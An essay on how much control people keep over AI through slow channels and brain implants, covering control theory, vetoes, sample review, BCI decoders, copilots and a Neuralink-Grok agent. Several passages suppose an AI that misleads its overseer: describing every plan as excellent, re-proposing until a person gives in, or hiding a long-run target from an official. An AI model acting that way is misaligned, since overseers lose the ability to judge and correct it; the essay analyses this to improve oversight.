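Most of this concerns the sense of agency and the pleasure of doing things. The player who says "left" still has effective control over which hoop the ball goes into. But the player in Angle's example does lose some effective control. A player who throws the ball can decide to throw underarm, or to miss on purpose so that a child can win. The player with the robot can't do either unless somebody has programmed the robot to allow it. So a slow interface can leave a person in control of the main choice but take away many smaller ones.

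None of the critics has found anyone making deliberate choices at hundreds of bits per second, and important choices are usually far slower than the rates in the table. The typist is only copying. A chess player who takes five minutes to choose among 30 legal moves conveys about five bits, or one bit a minute. An implant that transmitted the move instantly would save very little of the five minutes.

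### How many bits control needs

A slow controller can still be effective. The captain of a container ship, for example, can direct it by giving the helmsman a few words a minute.

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out a basic requirement for control in a 1956 textbook on cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. According to his law of requisite variety, a controller needs enough different responses to match the different disturbances it faces. Suppose that currents can push a ship off course by any of eight amounts, and that the rudder has only two settings, each of which shifts the course by a fixed amount. However good the pilot is, the ship can end up on at least

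8 disturbances ÷ 2 responses = 4 courses.

The currents create three bits of uncertainty (log₂8), and the rudder can remove one, leaving two. The pilot needs eight rudder settings to put the ship on the same course every time.

But eight settings are no use to a pilot who can't tell which way the ship is drifting. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd of MIT worked out how much that knowledge is worth. In a short paper from February 2000, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, they prove that

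ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C).

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and ΔH is the amount of uncertainty that the controller removes. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a teaching guide to the theorem, calls a controller "sighted" if it looks at the system before acting (closed-loop) and "blind" if it does not (open-loop). X is the state of the system and C is the state of the controller. I(X; C) is the information they share, or roughly how much the controller has learned about the system in a form that affects its actions. Under the theorem, each bit of this knowledge lets the controller remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than the best blind action could.

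Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a system that has two states and a controller that can either flip it or leave it alone. A lamp behind a wall, with a button that switches it between on and off, is such a system. If the lamp is equally likely to be on or off, someone who can't see it gains nothing by pressing the button, because the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off afterwards. A glance at the lamp gives them one bit of information, which lets them make sure it is off every time. If there were a second button that only turned the lamp off, they could do this without looking.

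A person can use an emergency stop without understanding anything about what an AI is doing, as long as the stop works and stopping is safe. But it halts good plans along with bad ones. To stop only the bad plans, a person needs enough information to tell them from the good ones.

Meeting the theorem's minimum doesn't guarantee control. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit uncertainty as a prerequisite for it. For example, a lamp that is always off is perfectly predictable, but someone who wants light doesn't control it.

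Controlling something that keeps changing requires a steady supply of information. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) shows that the minimum rate is the rate at which uncertainty about the system would grow if it were left alone. This matters for Musk's comparison between human bits and AI terabits. A computer might perform trillions of operations a second to keep a bakery's accounts, but the owner only has to correct the accounts as fast as they depart from what she wants, which might take a few bits a week.

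A person who has to make every correction themselves can still fall behind. If uncertainty grows at 100 bits per second and the person supplies 10, at least 90 bits remain each second, or 5,400 after a minute. Even if the person supplied 50 bits per second, the most generous figure in the table, at least 3,000 would remain after a minute. Nobody can deliberately steer such a system at every step. A person can hand the routine corrections to an AI and keep the important ones, but only if the AI makes its corrections in the direction the person wants.

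### Steering every step or saying no

Suppose a plan involves 1,000 yes-or-no choices, and the person is equally likely to want either answer to each. Conveying the answers takes 1,000 bits, or 100 seconds at 10 bits per second, even if the person knows them all immediately. If an AI makes the choices and the person only approves or vetoes the plan, that decision takes one bit to convey, or a tenth of a second.

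A person can do better than a veto without sending much more information. Choosing one of 1,024 complete plans takes 10 bits. In the game Twenty Questions, which Zheng and Meister use as an example of the speed of thought, 20 well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one item from about a million. An AI could likewise find out which of a million plans someone wanted from 20 answers, but its questions would have to divide the plans according to what the person cares about. If all 20 questions were about the color of a new hospital, the person would send just as many bits, but the AI would still decide the number of beds.

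A person who approves or rejects an AI's plans usually spends nearly all of that time reading them. An adult reads nonfiction at about 238 words a minute, so a 600-word plan takes about two and a half minutes to read. The yes-or-no answer is one bit, and an implant that sent it instantly would save a fraction of a second. Faster output, which is Musk's main concern, would therefore do little to speed up this task.

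*Leverage Laws* (2026), which models how people work with AI agents, also sees more room for improvement on the input side. It puts the ceiling for human output at about 20 bits per second, close to the speed of speech, and argues that a well-designed diagram can convey orders of magnitude more per second than prose. Zheng and Meister would presumably dispute the claim about diagrams, since they think people never extract more than about 10 bits per second from what they see. The two views can be partly reconciled, because a good diagram could help people find the information they need without increasing the total amount they absorb.

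A veto is a much weaker power than steering because it can't produce a plan that nobody offered. If the AI proposes only parking garages, a person who wants a hospital can't get one by rejecting them. If the AI answers each refusal with a slightly different version of the same plan until the person gives in, the veto only delays the result. A veto also has to arrive in time, which is impossible for the individual adjustments of a closed-loop implant.

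When an AI makes too many decisions to review, a person can check a sample. At two and a half minutes each, someone working an eight-hour day can review 192. Suppose the AI makes a million decisions a day and the person picks their 192 at random. If 1 percent of the decisions are bad in a way the person would recognize, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁹² ≈ 85 percent.

If only one decision in 10,000 is bad, the chance falls to about 2 percent, although the AI is still making 100 bad decisions a day. Doubling the person's reading speed would raise the chance to about 4 percent. So slow human checking can work well against common, recurring faults, but it is poor protection against a rare mistake that does serious damage the first time.

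### When the person doesn't know what they are approving

A veto can fail however fast the channel is. Suppose half of an AI's plans are good for the person and half are bad, and all the person knows about each one comes from the AI's description. Then

I(merit; answer) ≤ I(merit; description).

The formula means that the person's answer can't depend on the plan's merit more closely than the description does, whatever the speed of the connection. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. If the descriptions are always accurate, they carry one bit about each plan's merit, and the person can in principle reject every bad plan. If they are wrong one time in ten, equally often for good and bad plans, they carry only about half a bit. If the AI describes every plan as excellent, they carry none, and the person can do no better than guess.

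The formula no longer applies if the person can learn about the plan without relying on the AI that wrote it, for example by visiting the building site or asking a rival AI that has no reason to agree with the first. A slow independent source can therefore do more to preserve human control than a fast link to the AI that wrote the plan.

An accurate description can also be useless if the person doesn't understand it. A patient who can't read Finnish gains nothing from an honest consent form in Finnish, and receiving it a thousand times faster wouldn't help. In Touchette and Lloyd's formula, I(X; C) measures only the information that affects the controller's choice, not everything the controller is shown. The patient might sign every form or refuse every form, but either way the decision wouldn't depend on the treatment. Translating the form would help, and so would having a doctor spend half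 an hour explaining it.

The official with the permits had fewer of these problems. Each proposal truthfully stated what share of permits the AI would handle the following month, she understood it, and her veto worked. But she lacked information about the whole series. One more line in each proposal, stating the AI's 80 percent target, would have taken her a couple of seconds to read.

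## What implants transmit today, and how much the AI adds

Present implants are fast enough for a decision like the official's, which took one bit a month. But published speeds usually describe the output of the whole system, including what the AI supplies. To judge how much control an implant gives its user, one has to separate what the person sent from what the software filled in.

### Scoring a cursor

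Researchers usually test cursor control with a grid of squares. One square lights up at random, the user moves the cursor there and selects it, and another lights up. The usual score is

B = log₂(N − 1) × max(S_c − S_i, 0) / t,

where N is the number of squares, S_c the number of correct selections, S_i the number of incorrect ones, and t the time in seconds. The formula treats the grid as a keyboard with one key set aside for "delete", which is why it uses N − 1. Each mistake cancels a correct selection, because someone typing would have to spend a selection on deleting it.

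Suppose the grid has 36 squares, and in one minute a user makes 60 correct selections and 5 wrong ones. The score is

log₂35 × (60 − 5) / 60 ≈ 4.7 bits/s.

Because the squares light up at random, software that can't see which one is lit can't predict it, so the information has to come from the user's brain. A better decoder can lose less of that information, but it can't add any. The grid therefore isolates the human contribution fairly well, and much better than words per minute does.

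Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh had reached 8.0 bits per second. *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (Jin, 2026) gives the company's latest record as 11.32, which Neuralink says is more than most people without motor impairments can manage. On the 36-square grid, that would take about 132 selections a minute with no mistakes. So far this fits Zheng and Meister's prediction that a brain with an implant would communicate at about 10 bits per second, though one record doesn't show the upper limit.

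AI contributed to Neuralink's recent progress by making the signal easier to read. The company trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from its trial participants, or about 5.7 years of continuous brain activity, little of which had been labeled in detail (Łysoń, 2026, *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*). The model turns noisy, shifting spikes into a steadier description of what the neurons are doing. Jin reports that decoders built on it can keep working for weeks instead of days, and that some participants now calibrate for ten minutes a week instead of ten minutes a day. This kind of AI increases users' control because more of what they intend reaches the computer.

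Neuralink also showed a cursor that jumps to where the software predicts the user wants it. This saves the time it takes to cross the screen, but the user can no longer correct the cursor as it drifts toward the wrong button. That hardly matters in a grid test, but in an email program where "Delete" sits next to "Reply", the user would want to see where the cursor has landed before anything happens.

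### From handwriting to speech

Text is harder to score, because English is predictable and the software knows it. To compare systems, one can apply the same assumptions as for the expert typist, five characters per word and one bit per character:

bits per second = words per minute × 5 ÷ 60.

In 2021 Frank Willett and colleagues at Stanford published results from a man with a paralyzed hand who imagined writing letters with a pen. A decoder recognized the letters at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, with about 94 percent accuracy. Ordinary autocorrect, applied later, raised the accuracy above 99 percent. The man had sent nothing more, so the improvement came entirely from the software's model of English.

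Speech implants are faster than handwriting implants because people can attempt to say words faster than they can imagine writing them. The 2023 speech system that got nearly a quarter of its words wrong produced 62 words a minute. Accuracy has improved the most since then. In June 2026, Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, published a study in *Nature Medicine* about Casey Harrell, a man with ALS who has had an implant for several years. His speech system reached 99 percent accuracy, and he used it daily for two years without researchers present, according to *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026). He also held a full-time job. An earlier version of the study, which Card's group released in 2025, gives an average speed of about 56 words a minute over nearly two million words.

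Neuralink's figures are newer and based on less evidence. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) reports that one participant in the company's speech study reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with a 125,000-word vocabulary and 5.8 percent of words wrong. Neuralink has presented these numbers at a conference and on social media, without explaining what the participant was asked to say. It plans to enroll about six people in the study, whose main purpose is to check safety.

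| System | Words per minute | Bits per second | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting, 2021 | 18 | 1.5 | 6% of characters, before autocorrect |
| Stanford speech implant, 2023 | 62 | 5.2 | 24% of words |
| Harrell's speech implant, 2026 | 56 | 4.7 | 1% of words |
| Neuralink speech implant, 2026 | 75 | 6.3 | 5.8% of words |

The conversion does not account for errors. If only correct words count, the 2023 system's rate drops to about 47 words a minute, or 3.9 bits per second, which is lower than Harrell's.

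By this measure Neuralink's cursor is nearly twice as fast as its speech implant, but writing with it would be much slower. A user who kept up 11.32 bits per second on a 36-key screen keyboard would type about 26 words a minute, roughly a third of the speech rate. Picking one key out of 36 takes about five bits, but the average letter of English carries only about one bit of information, so most of the user's effort goes into specifying what a reader could have guessed. In a speech system, the language model predicts much of this instead, which works well as long as the user wants to say something likely.

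### When the user means something unlikely

A speech decoder multiplies the evidence from the brain by a sentence's probability in ordinary English. Suppose a farmer with such an implant tries to say "I've lost my goat." The sounds of "goat" and "coat" are close, and the signal favors "goat" by three to one. But the language model considers "I've lost my coat" 20 times as likely. The odds in favor of "coat" are then

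20 × 1/3 ≈ 6.7 to 1,

and the screen shows "I've lost my coat", although the evidence from the farmer's brain pointed to the goat.

Such errors are hard for a listener to catch because the resulting sentence sounds normal. They also consistently shift the wording toward what people usually say. The language model is therefore a great help for ordinary sentences, but people with an unusual name, a dialect or an odd sense of humor will have to correct it more often.

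The user can usually see the mistake, though, and correcting it takes very little information. During a three-day visit to a participant in October 2026, Neuralink's engineers built a keyboard that shows several likely alternatives when a word comes out wrong, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026). Choosing one of four words, for example, takes at most two bits, but if "goat" isn't among them, the farmer needs some way to spell it.

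The published accuracy figures are weak evidence of how often this happens in real life. To count errors, researchers need to know what the user meant, so they normally ask users to say scripted sentences. In September 2026, Paradromics, the company Angle runs, announced that its first participant had moved beyond such tasks. She chose her own words, answered open questions and talked to her grandchildren on the phone. That is much closer to what people want an implant for, but only she could tell whether the system had said what she meant. Harrell also had to judge his own sentences. In the 2025 version of Card's study, he marked about 92 percent of them as mostly correct, while 99 percent of words were correct in the formal tests. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is a reason to be careful about applying the higher one to conversation.

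### Deciding when someone has started to speak

Most speech implants decode attempted speech, in which users try to move their mouth and tongue, which can be tiring. In a 2025 paper in *Cell*, Erin Kunz, Willett and colleagues found that imagined speech produces similar but weaker patterns in the motor cortex. With four participants, they decoded imagined sentences from a 125,000-word vocabulary at up to 74 percent accuracy. The decoder also picked up some words that nobody had asked participants to say, such as numbers they were silently counting.

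The researchers tested two protections. They trained a decoder for attempted speech to treat imagined speech as silence, and made another system wait until the user imagined a password, "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognized more than 98 percent of the time. In slides for a German Ethics Council hearing, Willett (2025) called protecting the user's agency "a solvable engineering problem". He is probably right about accidental speech, since the goal is clear and engineers can count the failures.

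But convenience is a reason to do the opposite. Kenneth, the participant whom Neuralink's engineers visited, has had ALS for seven years. Before the visit, he had to press a button before speaking and again when he had finished, which is a burden for someone with his condition. The engineers replaced the button with software that detects when he is trying to speak. Küstür (2026) notes in *Neuralink, implantla üretilen sesi iPhone aramalarına taşıdı* that the company has not given the software's error rate.

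Even a low error rate could be a nuisance. If the software made one decision a second for 16 waking hours, and wrongly detected speech once in every 1,000 decisions, there would be about 58 false starts a day. If the system also required a password, and mistook other thoughts for it one time in 100, then assuming the two errors were independent, there would be about one false start every two days. A false start may be embarrassing in conversation, but it would be worse if the words went to a machine that acted on them.

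### Copilots for cursors and arms

Under shared control, the AI helps carry out a movement as well as interpret it. Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, tested this in a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Four participants, one of them paralyzed, wore EEG caps, which pick up a much weaker signal than an implant does. In one task, they moved a cursor to one of eight targets and held it there. An AI "copilot" used the cursor's movements to estimate which target the person was heading for and helped steer. The paralyzed participant's rate of hitting targets was 3.9 times as high with the copilot as without it.

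The user still chose the target. Picking one of eight equally likely targets takes three bits of information, and the software could get them only from the user's attempts to move. The copilot added the precision needed to reach the target and stay on it. In a second task, the participants used a robotic arm to move four blocks to new places while a camera showed the copilot where the blocks were. The paralyzed participant couldn't complete the task without the copilot but finished in about six and a half minutes with it, so sharing control gave this person much more control over where the blocks ended up.

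Such a copilot works well because it knows what a user might want. In these tasks there were a few targets or blocks, and the user wanted one of them. Suppose instead that someone wants to click on an empty spot 30 pixels to the left of a button, perhaps to place a drawing there. If the copilot supplies 60 percent of the final position and always aims for the button's center, the cursor lands

0.4 × 30 = 12 pixels

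from the center, which is probably still on the button. To hit the intended spot, the user would have to aim 75 pixels away. People could learn to do this, just as they learn to steer a car that pulls to one side, but they would have to realize that the software was pulling. Angle's complaint that assistance turns the user into a passenger is most convincing here, where it prevents someone from doing what they want. It is less convincing when the alternative is an arm that can't pick up the block at all.

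A copilot that only bends movements toward visible targets can also be easy to switch off. The user could try a few minutes with it and a few without it, and see fairly directly how much of their success depended on it.

### Bradford Smith's replies

AI can also write much more than the user does. Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant and the first with ALS, cannot speak and uses the implant to move a cursor. In spring 2025 he answered questions from the public on X, Musk's social network. He wrote some text and asked Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, to turn it into full answers. When people asked, he said that he had used AI to draft the answers and was responsible for their content.

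Smith also described an app that listened to conversations around him and used Grok to suggest replies, which it could read aloud in a copy of his old voice. When a friend wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses, Smith chose the app's suggestion of a bouquet of carrots, which he thought was creative and funny.

If the app shows three replies, choosing among them conveys at most log₂3, or about 1.6 bits. By the conversion used above, a 20-word reply contains about 100 bits, so Smith's choice would supply less than 2 percent of the information in a sentence his friend heard in his voice. The arrangement is better than that percentage makes it seem. People also choose greeting cards with messages somebody else wrote, and this rarely bothers anyone. Smith knew the joke wasn't his, liked it, and could have ignored it.

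Without AI suggestions, a man who can't speak takes so long to compose 20 words with a cursor that the conversation may have moved on, and he loses influence over his friends' decisions when he can't join in. Quick suggestions can give him more control over what happens in the room, even though he chooses fewer of the words himself.

His statement about responsibility makes him the author in the sense of formal authority, so anyone offended by an answer should complain to him and not to Grok. But he had effective control over the answers only if he read them and would have changed the ones he disagreed with. This is easy to believe of answers built from his own text. It is harder to believe of suggested replies, because he can reject all three but may not have time to write his own. Even if he approved every word, his friends might, over many conversations, come to know a slightly funnier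 or more agreeable man than he is.

### An imagined phrase that starts an agent

In October 2026 Neuralink connected an implant to an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out a task by itself over many steps. The company's posts of October 29 describe the prototypes from the three days with Kenneth, whose stated goal was to "rapidly prototype as many features as possible" for communicating by thought. In one prototype, the user imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and this starts a Grok agent on the computer. 凤凰网 reports that the agent took over the screen and opened YouTube. Küstür reports that Neuralink calls this an early example of what will become possible as communication between brain and computer improves, and that the posts give no figures for accuracy, delay or long-term reliability.

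Euronews' *Elon Musk'ın beyin çipi firması Neuralink insan beynini Grok'a bağladı* (2026) describes a Neuralink implant that turned Kenneth's imagined speech into a command, which Grok acted on. A person with a working voice could have said the same words to a laptop. The connection in the headline, between the human brain and Grok, is not the kind that matters for merger, because nothing in the demonstration put Grok's reasoning into Kenneth's head. It is a new way to give an AI instructions, the most modest of the four kinds of merger.

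It does show how little a person may need to send. Consider the command "Book me a table for two near the theater on Friday." It has 50 characters, so it carries about 50 bits, and at 75 words a minute the user needs about eight seconds to convey it. The agent then makes every later choice. If the booking takes 100 clicks, each on one of 32 equally likely options, the clicks amount to

100 × log₂32 = 500 bits.

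Even at Neuralink's record cursor speed, a user would need about 44 seconds to transmit those clicks, and far longer to read the pages in between. 凤凰网 makes a similar comparison and concludes that an agent multiplies what each thought can accomplish without adding electrodes.

That conclusion is correct, but accomplishing more is not the same as deciding more. The agent's 500 bits aren't a measure of lost control either. Most of the clicks follow from the command, such as choosing Friday on the calendar, or are matters of indifference, such as which menu to open first. Control is at stake in the choices the person would care about but didn't mention. Perhaps 16 restaurants near the theater have a table, each at four possible times, and the best one wants a deposit it won't refund. Settling these takes

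log₂16 + log₂4 + log₂2 = 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 bits,

or just over a second at 75 words a minute. The user could easily supply the missing bits if the agent asked. Reading a 60-word summary of the options would take about 15 seconds, so here too a faster implant would save very little.

Asking an agent to book a table is therefore ordinary delegation, like asking a travel agent or an assistant. The user sets the goal, the stakes are low, and a bad choice is usually easy to cancel. "Sell my house and put the money somewhere sensible" is also 50 characters long, or about 50 bits, but it leaves the agent thousands of choices that the owner would care about. The two requests differ in what the agent may do before it has to check with the user, which doesn't depend on the speed of the link.

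### Checking and stopping the agent

The command has to arrive correctly in the first place. The restaurant request has 11 words. If the decoder gets 5.8 percent of words wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that all 11 come through is

0.942¹¹ ≈ 52 percent.

At Harrell's 99 percent accuracy, the share of commands that arrive intact rises to about 90 percent. Real errors tend to cluster, which would leave more commands intact than this, and an agent can often guess what a garbled sentence meant. But it may also guess wrong and book a table for the wrong day. An agent therefore needs to ask what the user meant, or at least show the command and wait for a yes, which requires one bit from the user.

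Once the agent is running, the user has to be able to see what it is doing and interrupt it. An able-bodied person can grab the mouse or close the laptop. Someone who controls the computer only through an implant depends on the implant's software to stop the agent as well as to start it. Even if the agent has taken over the screen, the software must still detect the user's signals and give a stop signal priority over whatever the agent is doing.

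Suppose an agent performs two actions a second and its user notices a mistake after three seconds. Imagining a three-word stop phrase at 75 words a minute takes another 2.4 seconds, and decoding it might take one more. By then the agent has performed about 13 further actions. At a word error rate of 5.8 percent, there is also a 16 percent chance that at least one of the three words is decoded wrongly, although a detector built for that one phrase should do better. A simpler signal, such as an imagined squeeze of the hand that always means "stop", might take half a second in all. The agent would still perform seven further actions, six of them before the user noticed the mistake.

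A quicker stop signal is therefore worth having but can't do much about the three seconds. For anything hard to undo, such as a payment or a message to someone else, the agent would have to wait for approval. By McKee's standard, control also includes being able to undo what the system did, so the user would need a readable list of the agent's actions and a way to reverse them. A relative or carer with a physical off switch would be a useful backup if the user could call for help without using the computer.

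These are ordinary precautions, and most of them would also be good practice for agents that take typed commands, but they slow the agent down. A user who approves 20 steps at 15 seconds each spends five minutes on a restaurant booking that the agent could have finished alone in one minute. That user will be tempted to turn the approvals off, which may well be the right decision for a task like this.

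Kenneth used the implant quite differently on the same visit, when the engineers connected it to the phone's microphone channel and he called his wife. They had got to know each other over the phone, and according to 凤凰网 this was his first call to her in seven years. They teased each other as they used to. His wife would not have been talking to Kenneth if an agent had carried on the conversation for him, even though it could have done so faster and with fewer errors.

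## Whether users can tell when the machine is acting for them

If an agent had made Kenneth's phone call for him, he would have noticed, because it would have said things he hadn't thought of. A cursor that drifts toward the right button is harder to judge. The user was already trying to move it there, so the result looks the same whether the brain signal or the software mostly controlled it.

People ordinarily judge whether they are the ones acting by their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling their own actions. If that feeling is accurate, a person merged with an AI that began to act without them would feel they were losing control and could object. If it isn't, they might still feel in charge. Researchers have tested its accuracy by secretly changing what a device does and then asking people whether they were in control.

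### Comparing a prediction or judging by the result

Psychologists explain the sense of agency in two main ways. One explanation is that the brain compares what it predicted with what happened. When someone reaches for a light switch, the brain sends a command to the arm and uses a copy of that command to predict how the movement will look and feel. The movement feels like the person's own when it matches this prediction, but not when somebody jogs their elbow. Martín Muñoz, Berberich and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency*, describe this comparator model as widely accepted. The model also helps to explain why people rate a sound they make themselves as quieter than one from elsewhere, since the brain has already predicted their own sound.

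The other explanation is that people infer their control afterwards, from whether the result matched what they intended. *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) describes an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Wegner. Participants kept still in front of a mirror while a helper behind them stretched out both arms and moved them. Participants who heard an instruction before each movement reported some control over the helper's hands. They hadn't moved, so they had no command of their own to base a prediction on.

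The two accounts make different predictions about how much control people feel when a machine helps them. Suppose that someone steering a dot toward a target presses the wrong key, and the software discards the command. The person should feel less in control if they compare the dot's movement with their command, because the dot didn't follow it, but more in control if they infer control from the result, because the dot reaches the target.

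Many researchers now think that people use both kinds of evidence and rely more on whichever is more reliable at the time. A simplified version is

felt control = w × (match with prediction) + (1 − w) × (match with goal),

where each match lies between 0 and 1. With a keyboard that responds at once, w might be 0.8, and the discarded command would leave felt control at 0.2. A BCI responds late, sometimes misreads the user, and often provides no sensation from the muscles. If this lowers w to 0.3, the same discarded command leaves felt control at 0.7. I.e., the worse the interface, the more easily a good result can stand in for control. The weights here are invented, but experiments give some idea of the real ones.

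### Delayed, reversed and random cursors

*Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015) reports the most direct test. Fifteen healthy people, in groups of eight and seven, wore EEG caps and imagined clasping their left or right hand. A decoder used the signal to move a cursor left or right, and an arrow showed which edge of the screen to aim for. Participants trained until the decoder read the correct direction more than 75 percent of the time. After each trial, they said whether they had felt they were controlling the cursor.

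With the first group, the researchers delayed the cursor by up to 3.75 seconds, and on half the trials they also reversed it, so that imagining the left hand sent it right. When the cursor went the way the decoder indicated, people felt in control on 84 percent of trials with no added delay and 58 percent with the longest delay. When it went the opposite way, they felt in control on only 20 to 34 percent of trials, and the delay made no clear difference.

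The second group tried shorter delays, and those of up to a second had no measurable effect. For ordinary hand movements, a delay of 150 to 300 milliseconds can be enough to weaken felt control. People probably tolerate longer delays from a scalp BCI because it is already slow. The software in this one averaged the signal over a full second before moving the cursor.

So far the results fit the comparison account. But Evans and colleagues also looked at individual trials and found that the answers depended on how much of the time the cursor had moved toward the correct edge. On normal trials, people were as likely to say yes as no when it had gone the right way about 62 percent of the time. On reversed trials the figure was 67 or 68 percent, but the difference from normal trials was not statistically significant.

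On reversed trials, though, the cursor went the right way only when the decoder read the wrong direction. The decoder had to be wrong about two thirds of the time for someone to have an even chance of feeling in control. The more often these errors moved the cursor where people wanted it, the more in control they felt.

Once the analysis accounted for the cursor's visible movement, the decoder's performance explained only 0.07 percent of the remaining variation in people's answers. People therefore showed almost no separate awareness of whether they had produced the right signal. Skill could still affect their answers, because on normal trials a good signal moves the cursor the right way. The effect of delay may have a similar explanation. With a 3.75-second lag, the cursor at first follows brain activity from before the person began imagining the movement, so it presumably spends less time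 going the right way.

Both groups also had trials on which the cursor moved at random. On average, participants felt in control on 39 percent of these trials, but the standard deviation was 27 percentage points, so some people were rarely fooled and others were fooled most of the time. Their brain signals were as good on these trials as on the others. Again, they tended to feel in control when the cursor happened to move the right way.

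### A robotic hand

*How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021) reports more encouraging results. In two studies, with 27 and 30 people, participants imagined moving their right hand to make a robotic hand press a key. They then rated, from 0 to 10, how much the robotic hand's movement had followed their own will. The researchers didn't tell them how accurately the decoder was reading their brain signals, but people with more accurate decoders gave higher ratings. The correlation was 0.44 in the first study and 0.30 in the second, so accuracy accounted for about 19 and 9 percent of the variation in ratings.

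Caspar and colleagues take this as evidence that felt control over a BCI need not be an illusion. The finding is compatible with the cursor experiment, because the robotic-hand studies never separated the decoder's accuracy from what people saw. Someone with a good decoder sees the hand move when they try to move it and stay still when they don't, so they can judge the device by watching it. The cursor experiment broke that connection, and felt control then followed the visible result. The robotic-hand studies also included people whose decoders were barely better than guessing. In the second study, average accuracy was 59 percent on the first day and 62 percent on the next, where chance was 50 percent. Without a 75 percent minimum, differences in ability were easier to detect.

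Caspar's group also measured the sense of agency indirectly. People tend to perceive the gap between an action and its result as shorter when the action is voluntary, so participants estimated the time between the key press and the tone. On average, their estimates were about the same for the robotic hand as for their own finger, which might mean that people can feel agency without any sensation from the muscles. But the estimates differed in opposite directions at the shortest and longest gaps. At the shortest gap, they were longer for the robotic hand (290 milliseconds against 210), and at the longest gap they were shorter (541 against 624). The researchers also acknowledge that they had no involuntary movement for comparison.

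The measure may be unreliable. Martín Muñoz and colleagues had 25 people trigger a vibration or a tone by taking a step, or receive it without doing anything. An early brain response differed between the two cases, but the time estimates and the questionnaires showed no notable effect.

### Interfaces that do nothing

Some researchers have removed the user's influence altogether. In *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand*, Bashford and Mehring (2016) fitted 36 people with EEG caps and projected a virtual third hand onto the table between their own two. The EEG was not connected, and the hand moved at random on 80 percent of trials, but participants believed that imagining the hand closing would make it close. Afterwards 29 of the 36 agreed, to some degree, that they had controlled it.

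The participants' belief that the interface worked seems to have been essential to their sense of control. Eight came back for a session in which they knew it wasn't working, and none reported any control, although they saw the same hand and imagined the same movement. The participants' skin also reacted more strongly to the sight of the hand's fingers breaking when they believed they were controlling it.

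They could have discovered the trick quite easily. The hand moved on 80 percent of trials whatever they did, so if they had spent just two trials imagining nothing, the chance of seeing it move at least once would have been

1 − 0.2² = 96 percent.

But the participants were told to imagine the movement every time. Some trials required them to keep their real hands still, but none required them to keep the virtual hand still. So they often saw the virtual hand move when they wanted it to, but had no evidence of what it would have done otherwise, which is what effective control depends on.

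A newer experiment mixed real and fake control. Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, trained 30 healthy people to close a virtual hand by imagining the squeeze. On a third of the trials that followed, the decoder controlled when the hand closed. On the others, the hand closed between 3 and 5.5 seconds after a start signal, regardless of what the decoder read. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how far they had generated the movement. The average was 5.57 for real control and 5.75 for fake control, a difference well within chance. When told of the fake control at the end, all the participants said they had been unaware of it.

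The averages are a poor measure of how strong the feeling was, because participants had been asked to treat 5 as the midpoint and use the whole scale. But those instructions wouldn't have hidden a difference between real and fake trials if people had felt one. The timing matters more, because even with real control, the hand took several seconds to respond and nobody could predict exactly when it would, so a random delay seemed normal.

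People aren't always fooled to the same degree. *Embodied neurofeedback with an anthropomorphic robotic hand* (2016) reported average agency scores of 1.59 when a robotic hand followed the user's signal, 0.78 when it moved independently of the signal, and −0.35 when it did the opposite. The difference between the first two scores suggests that people have some ability to detect fake control, though it fell just short of statistical significance.

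Developers have good reasons to exaggerate a user's success. For example, someone recovering from a stroke may give up on a BCI that keeps failing. *Mine Works Better* (Ziadeh, Gulyas and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which users' average sense of control rose from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 7 when false successes raised the apparent success rate from 80 to 90 percent. In another experiment, by Barbero and Grosse-Wentrup, feedback that overstated people's success helped those who had been doing badly but made those who had been doing well perform worse.

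Even the graphics can affect how much control users feel. In an experiment by Ziadeh and colleagues, 22 people popped a virtual balloon by imagining making a fist, either with a lifelike hand or with two blocks on the screen. The decoder worked about equally well with both. The hand felt much more like part of the person's body, and among people with similar performance, those who had more of that feeling also felt more control.

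### Help that people don't notice

A helpful AI would be more like the software in an experiment by Wen and colleagues than like a fake interface, which deceives people without doing anything for them. Seventeen students used the left and right arrow keys, rather than a BCI, to steer a moving dot into a square. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. On half the trials, once the dot was heading roughly toward the square, the software discarded any command that would have turned it away.

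On these trials the software discarded about 42 percent of all commands. The students still reached the square faster and rated their control higher than when the dot carried out every command. Only one student noticed that the software was discarding commands.

The students were trying to reach the square and the software helped them do it, so they hadn't obviously lost anything they wanted. But they did lose the ability to go somewhere else. Like the cursor copilot, the software could help because it knew the target in advance.

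The help raised felt control only at the two longer delays. At 100 milliseconds it didn't change the ratings, although the software still discarded 31.5 percent of commands. This roughly fits the idea that people judge by the result mainly when they can't easily connect their commands with what follows. But it isn't a clean test, since at 100 milliseconds the students hardly needed the help and it didn't clearly improve their performance. It also isn't very reassuring that people could lose nearly a third of their commands without feeling less in control.

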